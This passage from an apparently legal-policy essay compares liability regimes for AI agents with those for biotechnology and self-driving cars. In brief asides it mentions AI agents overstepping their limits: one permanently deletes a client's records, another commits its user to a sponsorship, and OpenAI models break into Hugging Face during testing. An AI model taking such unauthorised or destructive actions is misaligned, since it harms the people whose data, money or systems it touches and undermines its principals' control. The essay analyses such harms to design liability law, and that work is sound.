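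The case for Section 230 carries over poorly to agents. It depends on the victim being able to sue the author instead, though the author sometimes can't be found, as Zeran discovered. When an agent deletes a folder, there is no such author. A host also receives millions of messages from strangers, whereas a developer can test its own agent before release. Section 230 as it stands would probably not block the physiotherapist's claim, because a deletion is not published information. In its August ruling on Perplexity's shopping agents, the Ninth Circuit similarly treated a person, not the software, as the one who accesses a computer (Techdirt's *negligence* page).

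The conditional version fits even worse in one respect. Notice and removal can limit the harm from a libel or a pirated film because the material stays online until somebody takes it down, but the physiotherapist could have complained only after her records were gone.

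## What happened when biotechnology was put under old laws and new ones?

Genetic engineering, which changes an organism's DNA directly in the laboratory, allows a better comparison than the internet does. In the 1980s, American and European governments faced the same technique, often used by the same companies. The US regulated it under existing statutes, while the European Community wrote new ones. The comparison is still imperfect, because Europeans came to distrust modified food more than Americans did, and that distrust influenced both the laws and how officials applied them.

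### Sorting products by use

A White House working group began studying the question in 1984. The government announced in the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology* (1986) that existing laws would mostly be adequate, and that they could protect the public and give companies certainty sooner than new legislation could. The group also saw no way to write a single statute for a technique that could produce drugs, foods, pesticides and much else. Easterbrook made a similar point about the law of horses ten years later.

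Officials therefore divided the work by what a product was for. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulated drugs and most food, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulated pesticides and many microbes, and the Department of Agriculture (USDA) regulated plants. In principle, regulators would judge the product and ignore the process that made it.

Using existing law worked well where every product already needed approval. In 1982, the FDA approved insulin from engineered bacteria after about five months, under the same law as any other drug. Elsewhere the fit was odd. For example, the EPA could regulate living microbes under its toxic chemicals statute only if a microbe counted as a "chemical substance". Fogleman (1987), in *Regulating Science*, objected that the older laws were designed for finished products, not research. Product liability law has the same weakness in the Hugging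 Face case, where OpenAI was testing its models, not selling them.

Crops were the oddest fit. USDA had power over "plant pests", organisms that damage plants, and in 1987 it began to treat an engineered plant as a possible pest if its developer had used a pest to make it. Most developers had, because they usually inserted genes using a soil bacterium that causes tumours in plants. A maize plant made this way needed a permit because of the bacterium, whatever the new gene did, so USDA was regulating the process despite the principle of regulating products.

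Developers could avoid review by changing their method. In 2011 USDA told the lawn company Scotts that it had no authority over a herbicide-resistant bluegrass made without material from plant pests. The resistance was irrelevant to the legal test, even though it could matter a great deal to a farmer trying to kill the grass.

### A salmon reviewed as a drug

In 1989 researchers in Canada injected a growth hormone gene into the eggs of Atlantic salmon. The fish, later sold as AquAdvantage, reached market size in roughly half the usual time. No American statute dealt with engineered animals, but the legal definition of a drug includes things intended to change the structure or function of an animal's body, so the inserted DNA qualified. The FDA's *AquAdvantage Salmon Approval Letter and Appendix* (2015) identifies the approved "drug" as a single copy of the DNA in a particular line of fish.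 When opponents challenged this reading in court, the judge conceded that such DNA might not seem like a drug in everyday speech but wrote that "it is the statutory definition that matters", Courthouse News reported.

UC Davis' *Fishy business* (2016), a blog post sympathetic to the technology, reports that the company AquaBounty opened a file with the FDA in 1995. The agency did not publish guidance on how it would regulate engineered animals until 2009, so AquaBounty ran studies for years without knowing exactly what it would have to prove. The FDA granted approval in November 2015, after the company had spent more than $60 million.

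Two months later the FDA had to block imports of the fish because Lisa Murkowski, a senator from Alaska, had added a labelling condition to a budget bill. The agency still billed AquaBounty $113,000 that year for its approved drug. The ban ended in 2019, and the company began selling fish from its American farm in 2021. By then a court had ruled that the FDA had not adequately explained why the environmental effects would be insignificant, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Institute for Fisheries Resources v. United States Food and Drug Administration* (2020). In December 2024 AquaBounty (2024) announced that it was closing its last farm and culling the fish.

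The drug statute served both AquaBounty and its critics badly. The company had to run tests designed for medicines. Its critics mostly feared that escaped fish would compete or breed with wild salmon. UC Davis notes that environmental law required the FDA to study these effects but did not let it refuse approval because of them.

Still, the old statute explains only part of the failure. Murkowski represents a state with a large wild salmon industry, and Agri-Pulse's *GE salmon company AquaBounty shuts down operations* mentions relentless litigation and a lack of consumer acceptance. A purpose-built law might have given AquaBounty a clear procedure in 1995, but it could not have made people buy the fish. The same drug law has since worked for other animals, with the FDA approving a pig engineered to lack an allergen in 2020 and virus-resistant pigs in 2025.

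### How USDA lost its new rule

USDA knew that its plant-pest test was outdated. In January 2004 it announced plans to revise its rules. In 2008 it proposed to also review engineered plants as possible "noxious weeds," a category that includes plants harmful to public health or the environment. The proposal received more than 88,000 comments, and USDA withdrew it in 2015. It published a second proposal in January 2017 and withdrew it that November.

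A third attempt became law in May 2020. The new rule exempted plants that conventional breeding could have produced, as well as new versions of plants whose trait and biological mechanism USDA had already reviewed. It left out the noxious-weed review.

Farming and environmental groups sued, and in December 2024 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California struck down the rule in *National Family Farm Coalition v. Vilsack* (2024). The judge accepted that Congress had let USDA decide whether to use its power over weeds. But in 2017 USDA had said that looking only for plant pests missed some risks, and in 2020 it kept that approach without addressing its own objection. It had also assumed that the risks of conventionally bred plants are acceptable, without mentioning a 2002 National Academy of Sciences study that called this assumption "not scientifically justified". The judge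 upheld the exemption for familiar traits because USDA had acknowledged the contrary evidence on that issue and explained why it disagreed.

The pre-2020 rules came back into force. At least 99 plants that USDA had exempted under the 2020 rule stayed exempt, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *USDA Reverts to Pre-2020 Regulatory Framework for Genetically Engineered Organisms*. In May 2026, USDA asked the public in its *Request for Information on Modified Organisms Subject to the Plant Protection Act* whether it should keep distinguishing between engineered and conventional organisms at all. The Congressional Research Service (2026) had reported that USDA expected to publish an interim rule that year. But in November the department was still handling a new maize under the old petition procedure, as Bergeson (2026) reported in *APHIS Seeks Comment on Petition Seeking Determination of Nonregulated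 Status for Corn*.

That procedure can be slow even for a popular product. In January 2020 a New York college petitioned USDA to deregulate an American chestnut engineered to tolerate the blight that had wiped out most of the species. USDA agreed more than six and a half years later, on 28 August 2026 (Bergeson 2026, *USDA Deregulates American Chestnut Genetically Engineered for Enhanced Blight Tolerance*).

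The episode counts against the view that old law adapts easily. An agency that changes its rules under an old statute has to give a court good reasons, and nearly 21 years after USDA began revising its rules, the pre-2020 versions were back in force. Congress could have enacted the same exemptions in a short statute without answering the 2002 study.

### Europe regulates the technique

The European Community adopted two directives in 1990, one on the contained use of modified organisms in laboratories and one on releasing them into the environment or selling them. A 2001 directive replaced the second and defines a genetically modified organism (GMO) as one whose genetic material has been altered in a way that does not occur naturally through mating or recombination. A GMO needs approval before release, whatever its purpose. The developer has to submit a risk assessment, and approval to sell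 must be renewed after at most ten years.

For crops, the usual procedure today has four steps:

1. The company applies, with safety data and a method for detecting the crop.
2. The European Food Safety Authority assesses the risks.
3. The European Commission drafts a decision and the member states vote on it.
4. If neither side has a large enough majority, the decision goes back to the Commission.

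The votes caused much of the delay. In 2001, Pioneer applied for approval of an insect-resistant maize called 1507 for cultivation. The safety authority repeatedly gave favourable opinions. In 2014, 19 of the 28 governments opposed approval, too few to reject it under the weighted voting rules. More than twenty years after the application, the Commission had still not approved the crop. BASF waited 13 years for approval of a starch potato and gave up selling it in Europe two years later. A court annulled the approval in 2013 on procedural grounds.

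Only one engineered crop is still grown commercially in the EU, a maize called MON 810. Regulators approved it in 1998, and farmers plant it mainly in Spain and Portugal. In the US, USDA had granted 96 petitions to deregulate crops by September 2013, and engineered varieties now cover more than 90% of the land planted with maize, soybeans and cotton.

Richard Smart, Matthias Blum and Justus Wesseler calculated in 2017 that crop approval took an average of 2,467 days in the US between 1998 and 2015, almost seven years, against 1,763 days in the EU between 1996 and 2015. These averages don't show that Europe was easier on developers, because the American figure includes years of field trials, nearly all the European approvals were for imports, and crops still awaiting approval, such as 1507, aren't counted.

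Costs are harder to separate because companies usually seek approval in several countries at once. A 2022 industry survey put the cost of bringing a new engineered crop trait to market at about $115 million, more than a third of it for regulatory work. The industry has an interest in reporting a high figure, but even half that amount would exclude most universities and small firms.

### Gene editing breaks the European definition

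The 2001 directive exempted plants produced by mutagenesis (causing mutations, for example by irradiating seeds and keeping any useful plants that grow). Gene editing can make a similar mutation at a chosen place in the genome. In July 2018 the EU Court of Justice ruled that the exemption covered only older methods with a long safety record. A breeder who caused thousands of random mutations with radiation was therefore exempt, while one who made a single known change with an editing tool needed full approval. The court's reading of a precautionary law was reasonable, but the resulting distinction made little sense as a measure of risk.

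Verfassungsblog's *New Genomic Techniques in Food and Feed* (2026) calls the EU's new law the most radical reform of its GMO rules in three decades. Regulators now judge edited plants by their final genetic make-up, not by how they were made, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026). Category 1 plants have changes comparable to those from conventional breeding, and once officials have verified this, they treat them as ordinary plants. Category 2 plants have more complex changes and still require risk assessment, authorisation and labelling, according to the European Commission's *New genomic techniques*. ISAAA's *European Parliament Approves New Rules for Genomic Techniques in Agriculture* adds that governments may ban the growing of category 2 plants on their territory and that organic farmers may use neither category.

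According to the European Commission (2026), Parliament and the Council adopted this regulation on 17 June 2026, and it entered into force on 16 July but will not apply until 17 July 2028. Until then, edited plants stay under the old rules. Europe will have taken ten years to undo the effect of one ruling. Unlike USDA's 2020 rule, however, this reform cannot be struck down merely because an agency explained itself badly.

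### How much was the law, and how much the politics?

Member states grew different numbers of engineered crops under the same European directives, so the legal text did not decide everything. Spain has grown MON 810, an engineered maize, since the 1990s, whereas Germany banned it in 2009. In 2015 the EU let governments opt out of growing approved crops, and 17 countries did so for their whole territory. By then EU officials had authorised 58 GMOs for food or animal feed under much the same system. European farmers fed their animals imported modified soya while their governments refused to let anyone grow similar crops at home.

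The same pattern appears in the United States. Monsanto shelved a herbicide-resistant wheat in 2004 because foreign buyers warned that they would stop buying American wheat. No regulator had yet decided on the crop, and USDA was still considering the company's petition to deregulate it. Most engineered maize and soya, by contrast, goes into feed, fuel and processed ingredients, where shoppers don't notice it.

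Politics and public opinion therefore explain much of the gap in the number of crops. The form of the law had a narrower effect. It determined who could stop a product and how often. In Europe, national governments voted on each crop, so opponents could campaign against every application. In the US, officials decided on each petition, and opponents had to persuade a court or a senator to intervene. Murkowski's import ban shows that US politicians could step in too, but it took an unusual effort. The EU's process-based definition also made every engineered plant a political question, including those that breeders could have produced by other means.

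### Who paid for contaminated crops

When engineered crops turned up where they should not have been, American courts handled the claims under ordinary tort law.

StarLink was a maize that produced its own insecticide. The EPA thought the insecticidal protein might cause allergies, so in 1998 it approved the maize for animal feed and industrial use only. Its maker, Aventis, had to ensure that farmers kept it apart from other maize and left a 660-foot buffer around it. But pollen drifts, and grain stores routinely mix the harvests of many farms. Aventis also allegedly failed to make some farmers sign the required contracts. In 2000, tests found StarLink in food, manufacturers recalled products, and foreign buyers began avoiding American maize.

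Officials tested 17 people who said StarLink had made them ill and found no sign of an allergic reaction to it. The damage was almost entirely commercial. Redick calls it a billion-dollar loss in *Engineering Legal Risk Management into Agricultural Biotechnology*. Growers of other maize received $110 million in a settlement, about 11% of that figure, though Aventis also paid others.

In 2002 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, in *In Re StarLink Corn Products Liability Litigation*, let the farmers sue Aventis for breaking the conditions of the EPA's approval. But federal pesticide law prevents states from adding requirements to a label that the EPA has approved, so the farmers could not argue that a careful company would have left a buffer of more than 660 feet. If Congress gave AI developers a federal licence with similar preemption, the physiotherapist could probably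 sue over a broken licence condition but not over a condition that was too weak.

The larger case involved LibertyLink, a rice that Bayer was not yet approved to sell. In 2006, traces of it appeared in commercial long-grain rice. European shops removed American rice from their shelves, and rice futures fell nearly 14%. USDA investigated for 14 months, could not establish how the contamination happened, and took no action against Bayer.

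The farmers did better in court. The federal judge rejected Bayer's defence based on the economic loss rule because the farmers alleged damage to their rice, land and equipment as well as lower prices, according to Open Legal Blog Archive's *Partial summary judgment granted in genetically modified rice MDL* (2009). But she dismissed their public nuisance claim. She also held that breaking USDA's rules did not by itself prove negligence, because the rules set goals without specifying exactly what a careful company must do.

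The farmers won every test trial anyway, and in 2011 Bayer agreed to pay $750 million, as Endres and Johnson (2011) report in *$750 Million Settlement in GM Rice Contamination*. Farmers could claim for market losses simply by producing a form that showed how many acres they had planted. Bayer could withdraw unless the farmers of at least 85% of the country's rice acreage joined. With about 11,000 farmers involved, the average was

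$750,000,000 ÷ 11,000 ≈ $68,000.

Under general negligence law, the farmers were therefore compensated for a mostly financial loss from a new technology within five years. Thousands of them had nearly identical claims, so they could afford expensive experts, an advantage most victims of AI agents would lack. The physiotherapist has only one claim, but the farmers' success on the economic loss rule is more useful to her. If a court accepts that deleting her records damaged property, she could also seek the income she lost as a result.

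Syngenta was later sued for selling a maize that was legal in the US but that China had not approved. *In re Syngenta AG MIR 162 Corn Litig* (Tushnet, 2015) summarises the claim that the maize spread through the American supply, China rejected shipments, and prices fell. Although Syngenta had complied with American safety rules, a federal judge let most of the negligence claims continue, and the company later settled for about $1.5 billion.

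### Germany's liability law

Germany wrote liability rules into its Genetic Engineering Act of 1990. An operator who works with modified organisms or releases them is strictly liable if their engineered properties cause death, injury or property damage. The victim still has to prove that a modified organism caused the harm. Courts then presume that the engineered properties were responsible, unless the operator shows that other properties of the organism probably were. The victim can also demand information from the operator.

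In return, the Act caps strict liability at €85 million per incident. If total claims reach €170 million, each victim gets half of what they claimed. Anyone who can prove negligence may still sue under ordinary law without the cap. For products approved for sale, product liability law applies instead, but the maker cannot argue that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time.

Bayer's settlement was worth about €520 million at the 2011 exchange rate. Under the German cap, strict liability would have paid at most

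€85 million ÷ €520 million ≈ 16%

of it. The rice farmers would have had to prove negligence to get the rest, as they did in America.

No published judgment appears to have awarded damages under the strict liability section in more than three decades. This is weak evidence about whether the section works, because German farmers grew only about 3,200 hectares of modified maize in 2008, the year before the ban. The law may also have reduced accidents by discouraging cultivation. A provision added in 2004 made it easier for farmers to claim against neighbours whose modified crops contaminated theirs, and if several neighbours might be responsible, each could be liable for the full amount. The German Farmers' Association advised its members not to plant such crops because of the liability risk.

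The Act also required risky operations to carry insurance or similar cover, but the government apparently never issued the detailed regulation needed to enforce the requirement. An AI liability statute with the same gap would leave victims depending on whatever money the defendant had.

### What would work for AI agents?

Neither approval system would suit AI models without major changes. The salmon that AquaBounty sold in 2021 had the same added gene as the fish made in 1989, but an AI developer may replace a model within months. Even a one-year review could end with approval of a model nobody wanted to use any more. Regulators could more sensibly approve a company's testing methods, which last longer than any one model.

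StarLink also shows the risk of approving a system for limited uses and relying on instructions to enforce the limits. Aventis was supposed to inform farmers, but grain store operators never saw the label on the seed bag. An AI developer might similarly allow its agent to delete files only where a recoverable bin exists, but that condition would have to pass through a software firm to an office manager who may not read it. The storage provider could enforce the condition much more reliably by refusing permanent deletions from agents.

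Europe's requirement for a detection method is probably the easiest feature to borrow. Tests showed whose gene was in the rice, so Bayer could not deny that it came from its product. The physiotherapist, by contrast, might find only that her folder was gone. A gap-filling statute could require agents to identify themselves and their operators to the services they use, which would help her bring a negligence claim without changing who has to pay. Some agents would still go undetected, just as some gene edits are indistinguishable from natural mutations. An agent that logs in with the office manager's password, for example, may look just like the office manager.

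## What happened when cars began to drive themselves?

A car has a number plate, a registered owner and usually an insurer, whereas an AI agent may leave no sign of who runs it. When software began to replace drivers, lawmakers could therefore build on a century of car law. American states mostly relied on that law and on permits, while Britain and Germany passed statutes on who is legally responsible for a car that drives itself.

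### Who is driving?

SAE International, an engineers' association, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. For liability, the boundary between levels 2 and 3 matters most. In a level 2 system, such as Tesla's Autopilot, the car steers and brakes, but a human must keep watching the road and remains the driver. At level 3 the car also monitors the road, and the human has to take over only when the car signals. At level 4, which includes Waymo's robotaxis, nobody has to be ready to take over as long as the car stays within the places and conditions its maker designed it for.

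A level describes the system's design, so a level 2 car stays at level 2 even if the driver stops paying attention, and someone who watches a film in one is driving carelessly.

Arizona prosecutors took much the same view of the first pedestrian death involving a self-driving test car. On 18 March 2018 an Uber car hit Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a dark road in Tempe. Uber employed Rafaela Vasquez to sit at the wheel and intervene if necessary, but police found that she had been streaming a television show on her phone. Federal investigators found that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her. Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside crossings. Uber also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving.

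Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks, and a county prosecutor found no basis for charging the company. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. The investigators named her inattention as the probable cause, so the charge was defensible. But they also criticised Uber's weak supervision of its operators, and only the employee faced prosecution. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", someone who absorbs the blame for a system they barely control.

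### Permits, and tickets with nobody to hand them to

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi with nobody aboard. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over.

Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. It alleged that the company had at first shown officials a video that ended before the dragging. Cruise disputed this. The company later paid a $1.5 million federal penalty and a $500,000 criminal fine over its reports of the crash, but losing the permits did it far more harm. General Motors, which had put more than $10 billion into Cruise, stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024.

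California could act within three weeks because Cruise needed the state's permission to operate. OpenAI didn't need a permit to test the models that broke into Hugging Face, so the state had none to suspend and had to ask a court for an order.

Minor violations caused a different problem because there was no driver to ticket. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, near San Francisco, stopped a Waymo car for an illegal U-turn but could not issue a ticket. AB 1777, a California statute that took effect in July 2026, lets officers send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance instead. The notice itself carries no fine, but the Department of Motor Vehicles can use it as evidence for action against the manufacturer's permit. Texas took a simpler approach in 2017 by making the owner of the driving system the "operator" under traffic law. Both statutes fill a gap in existing law by specifying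 who answers for a violation, without changing the traffic rules.

Federal law has a larger gap. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets standards for equipment such as brakes, and manufacturers certify their own compliance. States license drivers. Software that drives is arguably both equipment and driver, yet no federal standard covers how well it drives. In June 2026 the government proposed to stop requiring brake pedals in highly automated cars, according to Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that by July officials were also working on requirements for how such cars behave on the road. In September, more than eight years after Herzberg's death, the US Department of Transportation promised "the first safety standards for automated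 vehicle competency" in *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*.

NHTSA can still use its older recall power, which suits software well because a recall can correct the same mistake across a whole fleet. A court that punishes one bad human driver does little to improve the others. Waymo recalled about 3,500 vehicles after one of its cars drove into floodwater in Texas in April 2026. ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026) also describes the incident.

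### A jury divides the blame

The best-known American verdict on driving automation concerns a level 2 car. In April 2019 George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and struck a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon died, and Dillon Angulo was seriously injured.

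Their lawyers argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had exaggerated what it could do. Tesla blamed McGee, who had been pressing the accelerator and so overriding the cruise control. In August 2025 a Miami jury held McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It valued the harm at $129 million, which made Tesla's share

0.33 × $129 million ≈ $42.6 million.

The jurors added $200 million to punish Tesla, for a total of about $243 million. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the award in February 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

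Tesla appealed, and several groups filed briefs supporting it. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) stresses that the jury found the driver primarily responsible. That is a weak argument against punishment, because a company can be a third to blame and still have behaved outrageously. Business groups also object to a duty to adopt what the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) calls "non-standard automotive features". Learned Hand rejected a similar defence in the tugboat case.

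Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment against Tesla, or at least cut the punitive award to three times compensatory damages. If the court tripled only Tesla's share of those damages, the punitive award would fall to about $128 million and the total to about $170 million. The appeal was still pending in August 2026.

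If the liability finding is upheld, it will help people harmed by AI agents. The driver was legally in charge of the Tesla, but the jury still made the company pay for a design that allowed his inattention. A developer could face the same argument if its agent asks for approval so often that users stop reading the requests.

### Congress keeps trying

The House of Representatives passed a SELF DRIVE Act in 2017, but the Senate did not pass it. A new bill of the same name would be the first federal statute dedicated to the safety of autonomous vehicles, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A House subcommittee advanced the new bill by 12 votes to 11 in February 2026. Debbie Dingell, the Democrat who had co-sponsored it, withdrew her name and voted against it, Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported.

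Much of the dispute is about preemption, since the bill would limit what states and cities can regulate. Brooks (2026), testifying for the Center for Auto Safety, called some of the proposals before the committee "anti-consumer gifts to industry".

Congress has made more progress on driverless trucks than on driverless cars. In May 2026 the House transportation committee voted 62 to 2 for a highway bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, with a section on driverless commercial vehicles. The bill would require a manufacturer to present a "safety case", a documented argument that its truck is at least as safe as one with a human driver (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*). It would also confirm that existing federal preemption on truck safety applies to driverless trucks.

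By mid-November the transportation bill had not become law. Rick Larsen, the Democrat likely to chair the committee after his party's midterm victory, said he would not start from scratch (Wilson, 2026, *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*). Meanwhile, states were writing their own rules for autonomous trucks, amid public wariness and some litigation (Chenoweth, 2026, *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules*).

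### Britain makes the insurer pay first

Britain decided who would pay before it had any driverless cars. The *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* (2018) works like this:

1. A car on an official list causes an accident while driving itself, which means that no person is controlling it or needs to monitor it.
2. The car's insurer compensates anyone who suffers injury or property damage, including the person in the driving seat. The victim doesn't have to prove carelessness or a defect.
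3. The insurer can then claim the money from anybody else who would have been liable to the victim, such as the manufacturer of a defective car.

Compensation falls if the victim was partly to blame. The insurer owes nothing to the person in charge of the car if the accident happened solely because that person negligently let the car drive itself. If the owner skips a safety-critical software update, the policy may exclude the owner's injuries. The insurer still has to pay an outsider, such as a pedestrian, but can then try to recover the money from the owner.

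Clyde & Co's *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 completes journey and receives Royal Assent* (2018) calls this the "single insurer" approach. It helps victims largely because insurers handle so many claims. Suppose proving that a driving system is defective costs £1 million. A pedestrian with a £200,000 injury would never spend that, but an insurer with 500 similar claims would spend only £2,000 on each.

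The Act does not make the manufacturer's liability stricter. An insurer that can't prove fault or a defect bears the loss, and motorists eventually pay for it through their premiums. The manufacturer then has less reason to prevent the next accident, unless insurers charge more to insure its cars.

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) deals with safety and criminal responsibility. The government may authorise a car only if it can drive itself safely and legally, judged by principles that aim for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". Every authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company with enough money and competence to take responsibility for how it drives. If the car commits a traffic offence, the government can fine that company, order it to prevent a repetition or make it compensate other road users. Withholding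 safety information from the government is a crime, and the most serious version carries up to 14 years in prison, whereas Cruise paid only fines for its incomplete account.

The person in the driving seat becomes the "user-in-charge" and commits no offence for how the car drives itself. The immunity ends if the car signals the user to take over and the allotted time runs out. It also doesn't cover unpaid tolls, or a user who tampers with the car so that it drives itself where it shouldn't.

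Neither Vasquez nor McGee would have had this immunity, because Vasquez's job was to monitor the road and McGee's Autopilot required him to do the same. Britain addresses cases like McGee's by restricting marketing. From 7 January 2027, companies selling cars that only assist the driver may not use certain terms or otherwise imply that the driver can lawfully stop paying attention, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime*.

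Nobody yet knows how well the British system works. Companies could apply for permits to carry paying passengers from May 2026 (Bambridge, 2026, *UK opens door to robotaxis becoming commercial passenger services*). But Uber and the British company Wayve launched London's first robotaxi service in September under ordinary private-hire licences, which require a human driver. The driverless route was still unused, according to *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026). Jones Day expects the 2024 Act to come fully into force from late 2027 (*Driverless vehicles on British roads*, 2026).

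Waymo, by contrast, was providing more than 500,000 rides a week across eleven American metropolitan areas, by its own count in an announcement published by Zenzic. The US had no national liability statute for these cars, and the rules differed by state. This is good evidence that companies will invest billions without a special liability law. It doesn't prove that Britain's statutes slowed anyone down, because Waymo is American and naturally started at home.

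### Germany had less to change

Since 1909, German law has made a car's keeper, usually its owner, strictly liable for injuries the car causes in operation. Victims can also claim directly from the keeper's compulsory insurer. A pedestrian's claim therefore depends very little on whether a person or a program was driving.

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2017 to let drivers turn their attention away from the road while a suitable system drives, provided they stay ready to take over. The amendment also required the car to record who was in control, and it raised the cap on the keeper's strict liability for death and injury from €5 million to €10 million when such a system causes the accident. A 2021 amendment allowed level 4 cars in approved areas. Each car needs a human "technical supervisor" who can shut it down remotely, and the keeper's insurance must cover the supervisor.

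Existing doctrine succeeded here, but only because it was already strict. In most American states, by contrast, a crash victim has to prove that somebody was careless or that the car was defective.

### Two American proposals

Kenneth Abraham of the University of Virginia and Robert Rabin of Stanford proposed in 2019 to replace tort law for injuries caused by highly automated vehicles. Manufacturers would pay into a fund that would compensate anyone injured in the operation of their cars, without inquiry into fault or defects. In return, victims would give up the right to sue the manufacturer. The scheme resembles workers' compensation, under which American employers pay for workplace injuries regardless of fault. Abraham and Rabin would start it only when highly automated vehicles made up about a quarter of those on the road, so it would not cover people injured before then.

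Mark Geistfeld of New York University argued in 2017 that tort law could handle self-driving cars if courts judged the safety of the whole fleet. Cars running the same software in effect share one driver, so fleet-wide test data can show whether that driver is safe enough. He suggested a benchmark of at least halving the crash rate of conventional cars. A manufacturer that met it and warned buyers about the remaining risk would have met its legal duty, but would still be liable when a system malfunctioned. Federal regulators could then adopt the benchmark as a national performance standard, so that manufacturers would not face different standards from different state courts.

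Suppose human drivers would injure 100 people over a given number of trips and driverless cars would injure 20. Under Geistfeld's approach, the cars have beaten the benchmark, so the manufacturer owes those 20 people nothing unless a car malfunctioned or the manufacturer failed to warn of the risks. Abraham and Rabin's fund would pay all 20.

Ayres and Balkin left open whether a court should judge each harmful act or the care behind the whole system, and the two proposals give opposite answers. Geistfeld's method rewards a company for making roads safer, but a manufacturer that has passed the benchmark gains little in court by cutting the 20 injuries to 10. Abraham and Rabin's fund would keep rewarding such improvements if each company's contributions depended on its safety record. But manufacturers would also pay for accidents that no car could have avoided, which would raise the price of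 a technology that prevents most injuries.

### How safe are the cars?

Geistfeld's approach depends on data, and the best data come from Waymo. In a 2025 paper, Kristofer Kusano and other Waymo researchers compared the company's crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles in four American urban areas with estimates for human drivers on similar roads in the same areas. They adjusted for minor crashes that people never report. Crashes with serious injuries were 85% less frequent, and crashes that injured pedestrians were 92% less frequent. In Waymo's later figures, which cover 127 million miles to September 2025, the reduction in serious-injury crashes was about 90%.

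A 2024 study by researchers from Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re counted liability claims instead. It found two bodily injury claims over 25.3 million miles, compared with the roughly 26 that human drivers would have had over the same distance. Claims measure harm less precisely but better indicate who was at fault.

Waymo had an obvious interest in both results. But companies must report crashes of automated cars to NHTSA under a 2021 order, so outsiders can check much of the crash data. The gap is also too wide for small errors in the human estimate to explain. Deaths are different. Americans die on the roads at a rate of about 1.2 per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have caused roughly

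127 million × 1.2 ÷ 100 million ≈ 1.5

deaths over the same distance, which is too few for a useful comparison.

The baseline also matters, because the human average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. A car could beat that average and still fall short of Britain's "careful and competent" driver, although a 90% reduction is probably enough to meet both standards. The figures don't show how safe other companies' cars are.

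### What a general-purpose agent lacks

These rules depend on arrangements much older than self-driving cars. States already decided who could use public roads, so California could require a permit and take it away. Britain had required motorists to carry insurance since 1930, so Parliament could tell insurers to pay first. But nobody licenses the freight company to run an agent, and it may have no policy that covers what the agent does to strangers. Without one, the physiotherapist would have no insurer to claim from under Parliament's solution, so lawmakers would first have to make such insurance compulsory.

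A human baseline is harder to establish for AI agents. Waymo's miles are reasonably comparable to miles driven by people in the same city, and police and insurers have counted crashes for decades. Nobody records how often office managers delete the wrong folder. Researchers could measure the human error rate for one narrow job, but the same agent may also buy goods, answer emails and write software, and a good record at one task is little evidence of how well it will do another.

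The harm differs too. Crashes mostly injure people and damage cars, harms that accident law readily compensates. The British Act of 2018 covers death, injury and property damage. If Parliament copied it word for word for AI agents, the physiotherapist would still have to argue that her records were property, and Heyneman, whose agent committed him to a sponsorship while he slept, would get nothing.

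Legislators could therefore borrow most easily from the rules for self-driving cars when regulating AI agents that do one measurable job, such as paying invoices. An insurer could learn how much the agent's mistakes cost, and a regulator could compare the agent with human clerks.

### Should the law grade agents as it grades cars?

*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from the European think tank Interface, proposes five levels of autonomy for AI agents, modelled on British vehicle law. At the lowest levels, an agent performs narrow tasks under close supervision, and the user bears most of the liability. At level 5, it decides for itself when and how to act, with open access to outside systems, and liability shifts largely to the developer. Strict liability might be appropriate at this level. Interface expects this to encourage developers to build approval steps and emergency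 stops, because agents under more human control would expose them to less legal risk.

In one place the brief treats users as in charge up to level 3, but in another it says responsibility starts to move to developers at that level. The line is hard to draw, and Interface admits that researchers have no good way to measure an agent's autonomy. It also notes that Britain authorises cars before the public may rely on them, whereas nobody certifies agents, so users need to take more care in choosing one.

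Interface also recognises that users could reduce their liability by supervising less, a danger Kolt saw in agency law. The manufacturer mainly determines a car's level of autonomy, but a deployer can often change an agent's level in the settings. If the freight company turned off every confirmation request, its agent would become more autonomous and the developer would become more liable because of the company's choice. A workable rule would grade the agent as the developer supplied it and hold the deployer responsible for removing any safeguards.

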